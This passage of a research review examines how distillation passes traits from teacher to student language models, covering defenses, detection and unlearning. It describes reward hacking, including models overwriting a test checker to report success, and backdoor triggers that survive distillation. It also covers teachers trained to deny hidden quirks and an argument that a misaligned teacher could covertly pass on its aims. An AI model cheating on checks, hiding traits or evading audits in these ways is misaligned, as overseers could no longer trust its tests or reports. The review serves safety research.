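Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. It applies when the teacher and student start with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step toward its trait. If the student then takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, on any text, that step cannot move the student away from the teacher.

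Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, work through the algebra for one kind of network, and the core of the argument takes only a few lines. Call the teacher's change in weights $\Delta_T$. For a given input, let $J$ be the table that lists how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. After its step, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

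$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether the two changes point the same way, multiply them together weight by weight and add up the results:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative. If the teacher's step reduced some loss $L$, such as the loss on text that praises owls, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot increase $L$.

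Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at 0. Its preference for owls equals $a$, and its output on a number task equals $a + b$. Training on owls raises the teacher's $a$ to 2, so its number output also rises to 2. The student starts with both weights at 0 and is trained only to match the teacher's number output. Because both weights affect that output, a training step with a step size of 0.1 raises each by 0.2. The student's preference for owls therefore rises from 0 to 0.2, even though it trained only on numbers.

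The guarantee does not hold for a student with a different internal arrangement. If its number output were $b - a$, the same training would lower $a$ and make it like owls less. Even when the guarantee holds, the student may not change at all. If the number output depended only on $b$, the owl training would not affect the teacher's numbers, and no preference for owls would pass to the student.

The theorem covers one small step from a shared starting point, but real training takes many. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as a local statement that does not ensure the student keeps moving toward the teacher once the teacher has moved far away. A larger change in the teacher makes the signal clearer at first, but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers. The theorem also does not establish how large the effect is, or whether a trait can pass between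 models with different starting weights. It applies to the teacher's change as a whole, so if the teacher learned a hundred things, the student could move toward it overall while moving away from it on one of them.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the effect lasts beyond the first training step. They used a small network from Cloud and colleagues' work with thirteen outputs, ten for handwritten digits and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits with the first ten. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's other three outputs on images of random noise. It then recognized 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would give 10%, though single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

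At each of roughly 300 training steps, the researchers compared the direction of the student's training with the direction that would improve its digit recognition. The two directions agreed slightly on 78% of the steps. The average agreement was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When the researchers removed this small shared component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The component was enough to improve digit recognition because it kept acting in the same direction.

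Li and colleagues also show that the number of outputs the student copies limits how much can pass to it from the teacher. This may explain why the student in *Beyond Owls* learned a skill from the teacher's probabilities that it did not learn from the teacher's text. The probabilities gave it 32 values to copy at each token, instead of the single token in a written answer.

### The student learns a steering vector

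The theorem does not explain what a student learns that makes it prefer owls, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an account. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer revises. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to the activations to push the model toward some behavior.

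To get the teacher's vector, the team recorded the model's activations under the instruction to love cats and under a neutral instruction, then took the average difference. They got the student's vector by comparing the student's activations with the original model's, both under the neutral instruction. As training went on, the student's vector became more similar to the teacher's, while a control student's vector did not.

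The researchers then added and removed the vectors to see whether they caused the preference:

- They removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction to love cats. Students trained on the resulting numbers showed almost none of the effect.
- They gave the teacher no such instruction and added the vector instead. Students trained on its numbers acquired the preference.
- They added the student's vector to the original model, which then showed the preference without any training.
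- They cancelled the change along that vector in a trained student, which removed more than half of the preference.

The account also explains how numbers can pass on a preference for cats. Adding the vector makes the model more likely to talk about cats, but it also has side effects specific to that model, such as slightly different choices of numbers. Filtering removes the talk of cats and leaves the side effects. A copy of the same model can reproduce those most easily by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same vector would not produce the same numbers, so learning it would help less with reproducing them.

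If this is right, a trait should pass only when a vector can produce it. The team tried 16 animals on a Qwen model. For four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and the students did not learn to prefer those animals either.

The account is incomplete, as its supporters acknowledge. Cancelling the vector left part of the preference in place, and nearly all the tests used teachers that got their trait from an instruction, while real teachers get theirs from training. The theory also explains skills less well than preferences. Dubiński and colleagues searched for the single vector that would most improve letter counting, and it raised accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the student. When the count was higher than any in the teacher's training, the vector produced no correct answers, while the student got 11.1% right.

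Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would occur with the training methods companies use. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they adjusted all of the student's weights (full fine-tuning), which might suggest that the effect depends on adapters. But Tang and colleagues did find it under full fine-tuning, in a small model. Feng and colleagues suggest that the failures occur because full fine-tuning needs orders of magnitude more data than a small adapter to pass on the same trait. A developer that trains a student on billions of tokens might have enough data.

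### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Early failures to pass traits between unrelated models suggested that the teacher and student might need to share starting weights. Tang and colleagues tested this with families of small models whose training histories are public. Some models within these families differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data, so the researchers could change one condition at a time. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did.

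| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |
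| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits transfer much more strongly when the teacher and student share starting weights, but a weak effect remains when they don't. Between the two architectures, 774 students beat every control, while chance would rarely have produced more than 229. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came from training the student for so long that its general language ability declined, which a developer would notice.

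All of these students learned from numbers alone. The team also tried on-policy distillation, using the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary text that never mentioned the target animal, a bear. The student picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs with different architectures. In a comparison among small models, a teacher built from the same model as the student had no consistent advantage.

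This makes soft targets look much more dangerous than text, but the way they transfer a trait is less mysterious. The next-token probabilities include one for "bear" even where the word doesn't appear in the text. A teacher that favors bears raises that probability in many places, and the student learns to do the same. When the researchers removed all single-token spellings of ten animal names from the comparison, transfer from the 160-million-weight Pythia model to the 410-million-weight one almost disappeared, but some remained between copies of the same model. Hidden transfer seems to depend on the teacher and student being copies of the same model far more than transfer through the relevant words does.

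Testing the teacher may not show how much it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave their teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it. Moving the statements from the end of each document to the beginning left the teacher's preference about as strong but made its students' preference much weaker. Size also affected teachers and students differently. The smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. If this held generally, small students would be at less risk of acquiring traits from large teachers, but one small model is thin evidence.

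### Related traits and selected data

A developer that suspects its teacher flatters users might test the student for flattery and miss a related habit that the student picked up instead. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how a teacher's trait affects a student's other preferences, using sets of 30 colors, 30 cities and 30 animals. For each teacher, the study measured the change in the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers in that teacher's set. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald".

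In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% at least one of those answers came from the same group as the teacher's, such as the same family of colors. Similar clusters appeared when the teacher wrote mathematics solutions or Python code instead of numbers. The figures are for proportional gains, which can be large for an answer that stays rare, but the researchers report that the pattern also holds for final probabilities.

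A preference can also appear in another medium. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) passed a preference for an animal to a student through numbers, then used the student to interpret prompts for an image generator. The generator drew the animal more often than when the original model interpreted the prompts. Preferences for a color or style did not carry over to the images.

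Two other methods are closer to the way developers prepare data. In the first, called phantom transfer, a teacher with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers ordinary instructions. Rules and an AI judge told what to look for then filter out answers that refer to it. Students still acquire the preference, even when they come from a different model family than the teacher. However, Feng and colleagues report that later researchers found subtle traces of the preference in the filtered answers, often clear enough for people to identify. Phantom transfer between families may therefore be the result of weak filters rather than a hidden signal.

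In the second method, logit-linear selection, the teacher writes nothing. It only helps choose examples from an existing dataset, in which each example pairs a preferred answer $r^+$ with a rejected answer $r^-$ to the same prompt $p$. The researchers score each pair by how much an instruction $s$, such as one to love owls, shifts the teacher $\pi$ toward the preferred answer:

$$w = \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p, s)}{\pi(r^- \mid p, s)} - \log\frac{\pi(r^+ \mid p)}{\pi(r^- \mid p)}$$

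If the teacher normally assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one, and three times the probability when given the instruction, the score is $\log 3 - \log 2$, or about 0.41. The researchers keep the pairs with the highest scores and train the student on them. The student then acquires the trait, even though neither the teacher nor anyone else wrote the answers to express it.

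This adds to the concern about teachers that act as judges. A model that filters training examples adds no words, and a reviewer could find every example it keeps acceptable. But logit-linear selection picks pairs specifically for their fit with one trait, so a judge that selects for difficulty, as Meta's did for Maverick, would presumably pass on its preferences much more weakly, if at all.

### Attempts to block and detect it

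An obvious defense is to have another model reword the teacher's text. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which traits survived faithful paraphrasing, and even passed through text that contradicted them. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried rewording only the prompts, and the students still acquired the trait in many cases. Freezing some of the students' layers reduced the transfer a little, but the more layers they froze, the less mathematics the students learned.

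The paper's own method, liminal training, adds a penalty when the student's probabilities move away from those of the original model. The penalty is at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declines to zero. On number sequences, it cut the average gain in the animal's probability from 3.0 points to 0.2. On reasoning traces, it cut the gain from 3.3 points to 0.85, while the students improved in mathematics by 22.2 points instead of 23.0. A Llama model lost more of its improvement, 7.3 points. In the worst case, Gemma, preference for the animal still rose by 4.1 points.

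Other results make this defense look less dependable. When Kitkana and Arora applied liminal training to their digit networks, the students still recognized 49% of digits, compared with 55% without it. Liminal training slowed learning at first, but the students caught up as the penalty faded.

Feng and colleagues found that several ways of keeping a student close to its original state increased the transfer of traits. A student trained with a large adapter on 10,000 examples barely acquired a preference for cats, but it acquired a strong one when training penalized the size of the adapter's weights. With selected preference data, a stronger penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities also increased transfer. Their explanation is that these limits favor simple changes, and a general liking for cats may be a simpler way to fit the data than thousands of separate number patterns.

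It is not clear why a penalty on changing probabilities helped in one study and hurt in another. The kind of training and the timing both differed, and Yanagisawa and colleagues found that the penalty worked best early on. For now, a developer can't assume that a cautious training method will reduce the transfer of unwanted traits, and would have to measure the effect.

Detection may be more promising. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, reason that if an instruction shaped a dataset, it should predict that dataset better than any other instruction. Their method first finds a set of numbers that acts as a system prompt and makes the data as likely as possible. It then asks the model to put this prompt into words and keeps the sentences that best fit the data. These sentences named the teacher's animal in 18 of 20 runs, compared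 with 7 for the best earlier method. From one set of cat data, the method recovered a description of an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

The method sometimes worked even when the student had learned nothing from the data, so a developer could use it to flag data that might affect a later student. It also identified the instruction behind selected preference data. But it is designed to find traits that a prompt can express, and it was less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. It would probably miss a skill such as letter counting, since *Beyond Owls* found no prompt that matched what the students had learned.

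Amjith and colleagues propose examining the student instead of the data. Their technique reads the trait from the trained model's weights, and it worked on nearly every student they tested, including students whose trait never appeared in generated images. Tests of both techniques have mostly involved one planted preference, but a real student would have acquired many tendencies at once, most of them harmless.

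### Which real teachers meet the condition

Behemoth and Maverick cannot have started from the same weights, because Behemoth has far more of them. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the high rates of transfer between copies of one model are weak evidence of what passed from Behemoth to Maverick. The same is true of the Qwen and Llama models that learned from DeepSeek's R1, and of any Gemma model whose teacher was larger.

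The specialists that developers merge into one student meet the condition, because they start as copies of the same model as the student. They also teach the student through their probabilities, so the two conditions that most favor transfer are both present. Developers can't easily avoid this by starting each specialist from a different model, because Ma and colleagues found that the shared origin helps keep training stable. If reinforcement learning gave a coding specialist a habit of exploiting weak tests, the student might acquire some of that habit even from tasks that offered no test to exploit. This is an inference, because the experiments used traits that researchers had planted, and a specialist's own habits might pass more weakly or not at all.

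A model built on an unreleased model's base could also meet the condition, because the two would share their starting weights. OpenAI kept the base of GPT-6.1 Astra for later models. If it trained one of them on text that the finished Astra had written, removing every example of overstepping from that text might not stop the later model from learning to overstep. No published source shows that OpenAI has done this.

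In a pair like Behemoth and Maverick, traits probably pass mainly through ordinary distillation rather than subliminal learning. Researchers have to filter their data severely to show that a trait can pass without being mentioned, but developers distil on broad text, where a teacher's tendencies can show in many places. Suppose Behemoth gave a slightly high probability to "You're right" after somebody in a dialogue made a false claim. Maverick would have learned the same leaning from the soft targets wherever its training text contained such a dialogue. This would not require shared weights, hidden signals or any intent to pass the tendency on.

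This too is an inference, because Meta has published no test of it. The nearest evidence is the bear experiment, in which a preference passed between different architectures through the teacher's probabilities. However, the test that traced it to animal names used models from a single family. The effect may have been weaker in Maverick because Meta mixed the soft targets with the actual next tokens, which don't depend on the teacher. Behemoth was also still in pretraining, when most of a model's leanings come from its data, and Maverick could have picked up many of the same leanings from its own data. Only the missing run without a teacher could separate Behemoth's influence from that of the data.

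## Would a deceptive or rule-breaking teacher produce a student like itself?

A preference for owls is harmless, and the researchers who planted it knew what to look for. A developer has more reason to worry about a teacher that cheats on its tests or lies about what it has done. Some of this behavior appears in the text the teacher writes, and a student can copy it from there. A teacher may also hide the behavior or show it only in certain circumstances, and the student might then learn the behavior without learning to hide it.

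### Learning to cheat from a few examples

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task, for example by altering the test that checks the work. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small environment to test whether students learn it from a teacher. A model is given several numbers and has to combine them with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. It can edit two files, one containing the problem and the other a program that checks the answer. Instead of writing a correct expression, it can cheat by replacing the checker with a line that always reports success.

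The teacher was OpenAI's o4-mini. Nobody told it to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. The researchers collected about 16,000 attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the checker. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating.

The students were Qwen and Llama models, so none of them shared starting weights with the teacher. After training on these attempts, they hardly ever cheated, so a safety test at that point would have found almost nothing wrong. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning that rewarded any solution the checker accepted. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights then cheated on 96% of problems, though it had stayed honest when it went through reinforcement learning without the teacher's examples.

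Some students were less susceptible. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights stayed honest throughout, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time. But one of those, a Llama model with 3 billion weights, cheated about 80% of the time when the researchers raised the share of its training examples that contained cheating to 5% or more.

The cheating also spread beyond the arithmetic game. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the 7-billion-weight Qwen model originally cheated in 3% of the solutions that passed the tests it could see, and this rose to 38% after both stages of training. It couldn't disable the checker there, so it wrote programs that returned the expected answers to the visible tests. It seems to have learned a general tendency to cheat as well as o4-mini's particular trick.

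When Khalifa and colleagues removed every cheat from the examples, the same model did not cheat during reinforcement learning and properly solved about 78% of the problems, its best result under any condition. They could find every cheat because a sum is either right or wrong, but software can rarely be checked so cleanly. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) used two automatic detectors to screen correct-looking answers to problems with planted loopholes. Of the answers the better detector let through, 88% passed further tests designed to expose cheating, compared with 71% for the other. This was a harder case than o4-mini's occasional lapses, but the 12% that failed is ten times the share of cheats in the examples that corrupted the Qwen model.

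Even perfect filtering of a teacher's outputs may not stop a student from learning to cheat. The LessWrong post *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. It cheated 28% of the time. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checking them with an AI judge and partly by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the instruction. After this training, it cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind.

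The likely reason is the reasoning traces that came with the solutions. Half of them mentioned the tests, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. The student apparently learned to reason about passing tests and sometimes acted on that reasoning. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help confirm this, but the post reports no such run. The experiment was small, with 146 training examples, and the same data made GPT-4o cheat more but reduced cheating in GPT-4.1, which had cheated a great deal to begin with.

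### From one bad habit to many

A student that copies one bad habit may develop others that were not in its training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code, and it began to endorse rule by AI and express misogyny. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, found that training a model on examples of cheating at harmless tasks can also lead to wider misbehavior.

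One possible explanation is that a model that has learned that cheating is wrong takes on a worse character overall when it learns to cheat. If so, teaching it that cheating is acceptable should limit this effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the model later learned to cheat on coding problems.

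Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested whether teachers trained to give harmful answers on one narrow kind of task, such as medical advice, would produce harmful students. The harmful behavior spread more easily to the same task on a new subject than to a new task on the same subject. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary.

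The students started as copies of the teachers' original, well-behaved model and learned from the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. One set of prompts was ordinary requests, and the researchers removed any misaligned answers to these. The other set was mathematics problems. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, a judging model rated 6.7% of the original's answers and 83.3% of the teachers' answers as coherent but misaligned, with the students in between.

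| What the student learned from | Ordinary requests | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's written answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's probabilities on its own answers | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's answers | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Students trained on ordinary requests took on between two-thirds and 85% of the teacher's added misalignment, even though the filter had removed every answer it recognised as bad. Those trained on mathematics took on between a quarter and a third, despite having six times as many examples. Askin and colleagues suggest that some prompts leave more room for a harmful answer that still makes sense. A question about a risky investment leaves far more room than a mathematics problem does.

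The teacher made students more misaligned even when it wrote none of the training text. Their misalignment rose to 21.8% when they matched the teacher's probabilities on the mathematics dataset's own reference solutions. In a separate test of on-policy distillation, the researchers removed all of the student's misaligned answers before training, which made no difference to the result. All the students were copies of the teacher's original model, so these figures are probably too high for a pair like Behemoth and Maverick.

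### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data. A model that behaved well in tests but badly in real use would follow the same pattern, with signs of real use as the trigger.

A backdoored teacher behaves normally without its trigger, so its ordinary text gives a student little to copy. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) found that ordinary backdoors worked about 20% of the time in teachers and less than 6% of the time in students trained on clean data, but it also showed that attackers can design backdoors to survive distillation. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) gave teachers a harmless backdoor that made them refuse requests containing a trigger at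 least 99% of the time. Their students learned from answers to ordinary instructions, with no examples of the backdoor.

| Student | Refusals after learning from text | Refusals after learning from probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, same size as its teacher | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen, smaller than its teacher | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma, same size as its teacher | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller than its teacher | 0.0% | 56.5% |

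These results are for the most successful of four triggers, so they are closer to a worst case than an average. They suggest that developers worried about hidden rules should be more careful with soft targets than with written answers. Perhaps the backdoor makes refusal slightly more likely even on clean prompts, and this change affects the probabilities but is too small to appear in the text.

If the trigger gets into the student's data, the student may learn to respond to it without the teacher. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, trained students on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained a trigger and led to a refusal. For a second group of students, they replaced the teacher's answers to the other prompts with human-written ones. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, Llama and Gemma students in the second group still refused about 90% of the time,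 so the behavior had come mostly from the 150 examples. Only the smallest student, a Qwen model with half a billion weights, needed the teacher. It refused 10% of the time without one, 62% after learning from the teacher's text, and 95% when it also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

The students did not always copy the teacher's rule exactly. Qwen teachers that had learned a trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 99% of prompts ending in some other meaningless string, while their students refused 44%. Gemma teachers responded to the trigger anywhere in a prompt, but their students responded only when it came at the end. A test that exposed a backdoor in the teacher could therefore miss it in the student. Sumit and colleagues recommend testing both models on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions.

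### When the teacher keeps a secret

A deceptive teacher has both a bad trait and a habit of hiding it, and a student might learn one faster than the other. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, 2026) tested this with 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Earlier researchers had given each version a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it to deny the quirk when asked. Prasanna and colleagues trained the original Llama on these models' answers to ordinary chat requests and on their probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens.

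Under direct questioning, the teachers confessed to their quirks 22% of the time on average. The students confessed to their teachers' quirks 65% of the time at the point in training when they did so most often. Students of a teacher with no quirk rarely made the same confessions, so the questioning alone did not explain the result. One teacher's quirk was to grow more peppy as a conversation went on. Its student described this habit even though it had trained only on single replies, where no such change could appear.

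For some quirks, confessions rose early in training and then fell, apparently because the students learned the secret before they learned to deny it. A developer that tested only the finished student could therefore miss a quirk that an earlier version would have admitted.

The advantage also depended on how closely the models were related. A Llama student with 8 billion weights confessed only 18% of the time after training on the same data. It probably learned less about the quirk because it had different starting weights, but a low confession rate could also mean it hid the quirk better. With teachers that had received a different kind of training in denial, confessions rose only from 0.3% to 7%. Those teachers may have been better at hiding their quirks, or may have had little awareness of them to pass on.

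### Habits that spread in released models

The best-documented case in a commercial product is much less sinister. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional personality called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its mentions of "goblin". A reward meant to encourage that personality had favored answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets the company checked.

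The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion in answers given without the Nerdy instruction. OpenAI believes that some of the model's answers then went into later training examples and reinforced the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

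The goblin case is good evidence that a slight preference in a reward can become a product's habit without anyone intending it. It is weaker evidence that the habit passed from one model to the next through their writing, because OpenAI does not report training a version of GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples. OpenAI could search for the word "goblin", but a tendency to exaggerate how well a task went would be much harder to find because no single word identifies it.

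Working habits can also pass between companies' models. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model trained on Claude's work. The student used every type of action the teacher used, but relied more heavily on a few. Any two models given the same tools would probably overlap somewhat. Copying the teacher's patterns also seems to have done little to help the student succeed, since its successful attempts shared 20.4% of those patterns and its failed attempts shared 19.3%.

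### A teacher that wants to pass something on

In all of these cases, traits pass to the student as a side effect of training. The worst case is a teacher that passes them on deliberately. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The teacher has aims that its developer does not want.
2. It can tell that its outputs will train another model.
3. It can shape those outputs, without anyone noticing, so that they pass on its aims.
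4. The student keeps those aims through its own later training.

If all four are true, the developer releases a model with the teacher's aims, even though the public never had access to the teacher.

The first premise goes well beyond the evidence on cheating. Khalifa and colleagues point out that reward hacking needs only a loophole and a reward for using it. Lying about completed work is closer to what the premise requires, but a model could learn that too if its training rewarded reports that sounded successful. Prasanna and colleagues say that no existing test model reliably evades audits through strategy, so they had to use models trained to deny a quirk. But a model that was good at evading audits would look well behaved, so the lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring.

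The second premise is easier to accept for a finished assistant. Companies publish papers about distillation, later models train on internet text that may include those papers, and a request for hundreds of thousands of worked solutions strongly suggests distillation. The premise is much less plausible for a teacher like Behemoth, which supplied probabilities while still in pretraining and had no request to interpret.

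The third premise requires the most skill from the teacher. Researchers have chosen training data that passes on a trait without visibly showing it, but they could inspect the models and run the training repeatedly. A teacher would have to do something similar while answering questions, and if the student had different starting weights, the teacher would also have to predict how a different network would respond. Prasanna and colleagues warn that a model might manage this if it could hide messages in its text or reason in a form people can't read, though they did not test such a model.

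But a misaligned teacher may not need a strategy to pass on its misalignment. The teachers in Askin and colleagues' experiments passed on much of theirs without trying to, so the argument doesn't need its second and third premises when the teacher and student are closely related. A teacher without a strategy also can't control what the student picks up, and the student may take on the teacher's aims but not its ability to hide them.

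The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. Askin and colleagues restored misaligned students almost to their original behavior by training them with a well-behaved teacher, and the subject of the training made little difference. But earlier work cited by Sumit and colleagues found that backdoors can persist through safety training. Reinforcement learning also turned a barely visible trace of cheating into the Qwen model's normal behavior. Later training probably removes traits that it elicits and corrects, leaves those that never appear during training, and strengthens those it happens to reward.

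Developers post-train and test the student separately, which gives them a chance to catch what the teacher passed on. The tests have to come after reinforcement learning, because cheating may not appear until then, and they have to include whatever circumstances bring the trait out.

A weaker student may also be bad at deception. Prasanna and colleagues build on this in their Distillation Double Bind argument. If a misaligned teacher passes its misalignment to a weak student, an audit of the student can expose it. If it doesn't, the developer gets a more capable model that it can trust. The teacher avoids both outcomes only if the student becomes misaligned and skilled enough to hide it. The researchers present this as a conceptual argument and did not test it as a whole. The argument is also less reassuring for the specialists that companies merge into their products, since the student is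 usually as large as its teachers.

Another reason for optimism is that most teaching data is ordinary work, such as mathematics, which passed on far less misalignment than general requests did. Prasanna and colleagues likewise found that mathematics alone passed on too little of a teacher's preference for a particular animal to be useful for their experiments. But o4-mini cheated during ordinary coding, and an AI agent that lies about its work is likely to do so in the same records a developer would use for training.

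### Training on a shelved model's correct answers

Suppose a developer shelves a large model because it lied to testers about its actions. The developer then has it solve thousands of mathematics and programming problems, keeps only the correct solutions and trains a smaller model on them. A company has good reason to salvage something from an expensive model it can't release. OpenAI plans to do so with GPT-6.1 Astra's base, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

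The smaller model would probably get better at mathematics and programming. Whether it also learned to cheat would depend first on how the developer decided which solutions were correct. If the developer kept every program that passed its tests, a few cheating solutions could remain in the training data, and later reinforcement learning might make cheating more common. The Countdown-Code results suggest that this risk would be much smaller if the developer could verify that each solution was honest. The reasoning traces would still be a concern, because GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training on honest solutions whose reasoning dwelt on the tests. Removing the traces might help, but the smaller model would lose some of the most useful training material.

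Other kinds of misbehavior would probably transfer weakly, because the data consists of technical problems and a smaller student starts from different weights than its teacher. The risk would be greater for a student built on the shelved model's own base. Askin and colleagues' students shared their teacher's starting weights, and even training on mathematics roughly quadrupled their misalignment.

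The experiments do not show whether lying itself would pass from teacher to student. Their teachers cheated on tests, gave harmful advice, obeyed a trigger or denied a planted quirk, but none was a powerful model that had learned to mislead people about its work. A correct solution to a mathematics problem also contains no report to a tester that the student could imitate. A developer could test this by training two students from the same starting model, one on the shelved model's solutions and the other on a trusted model's solutions to the same problems. The developer would then put both students through the same reinforcement learning, give them long tasks, and check their accounts of what they did against the logs.

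## Can a developer pass on the useful skills and hold back the rest?

A student model never learns everything its teacher knows. If the developer could choose what the student misses, it could use distillation to give the public a model that helps with biology homework but is bad at designing pathogens. Small experiments suggest that this can work for a skill the developer can name and isolate. It is harder when the unwanted part is a tendency nobody has noticed, or when it depends on the same abilities as the useful part.

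### Suppressing a skill before distilling

Unlearning methods make a trained model stop showing a skill, but a few steps of further training on the subject usually bring it back. Anyone who downloads the model can do that training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the skill is much harder to bring back in a student distilled from the model after unlearning, as long as the student starts from random weights.

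The researchers first tested whether a model's outputs show what it could easily relearn. They trained a small language model, with 100 million weights, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an identical network on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. To a user, the bilingual model appeared to have lost its Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one recovered the language far faster. A network that started from random weights and copied the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

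The likely reason is that fine-tuning can change what a model does without erasing what it has learned. The bilingual model's weights could still hold most of its Korean vocabulary and grammar, with some smaller change keeping them from affecting the output. Retraining would then only have to reverse that change. The random network had no Korean to recover, and the outputs it copied did little to help it learn any.

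A developer that already had a perfect English-only model could release it without distilling it, so the team repeated the test with teachers suppressed by three ordinary unlearning methods. One of these, maximum entropy, trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the unwanted material. Within 100 training steps, the model's loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 12.4, which is close to random guessing among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, while its English loss barely changed. The researchers then trained a randomly initialized network of the same design to match this model's probabilities on the original mixture of English and Korean. The student relearned Korean much more slowly than its suppressed teacher did, and in some of the tests the students were nearly as resistant to relearning as a model that had never seen the unwanted material.

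In a second set of experiments, the goal was to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. Maximum entropy left the teacher with about 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. A method that scrambles the model's internal activations left it with 62% and 6.8%, and this weaker suppression made the teacher's student easier to retrain.

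This recipe fits some real distillation methods better than others. In it, the student read Korean text but learned only from the teacher's near-useless predictions about it. Meta mixed Behemoth's soft targets with the actual next tokens, so a student trained that way would learn Korean from the text itself, regardless of the teacher's predictions. In codistillation, the developer would have to suppress a skill while the teacher was still acquiring it. When companies merge specialist models into one product, the student is already pretrained, so it may have the unwanted skill before distillation starts.

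### What it costs

Distilling into a randomly initialised network took as many training steps as pretraining the original model. The saving over training a new model on filtered text came from having to label less than 0.01% of the pretraining data instead of all of it.

To reduce the computing cost, Lee and colleagues damaged the suppressed model instead of replacing it, then used distillation to repair it. The damaged student's weights are

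$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

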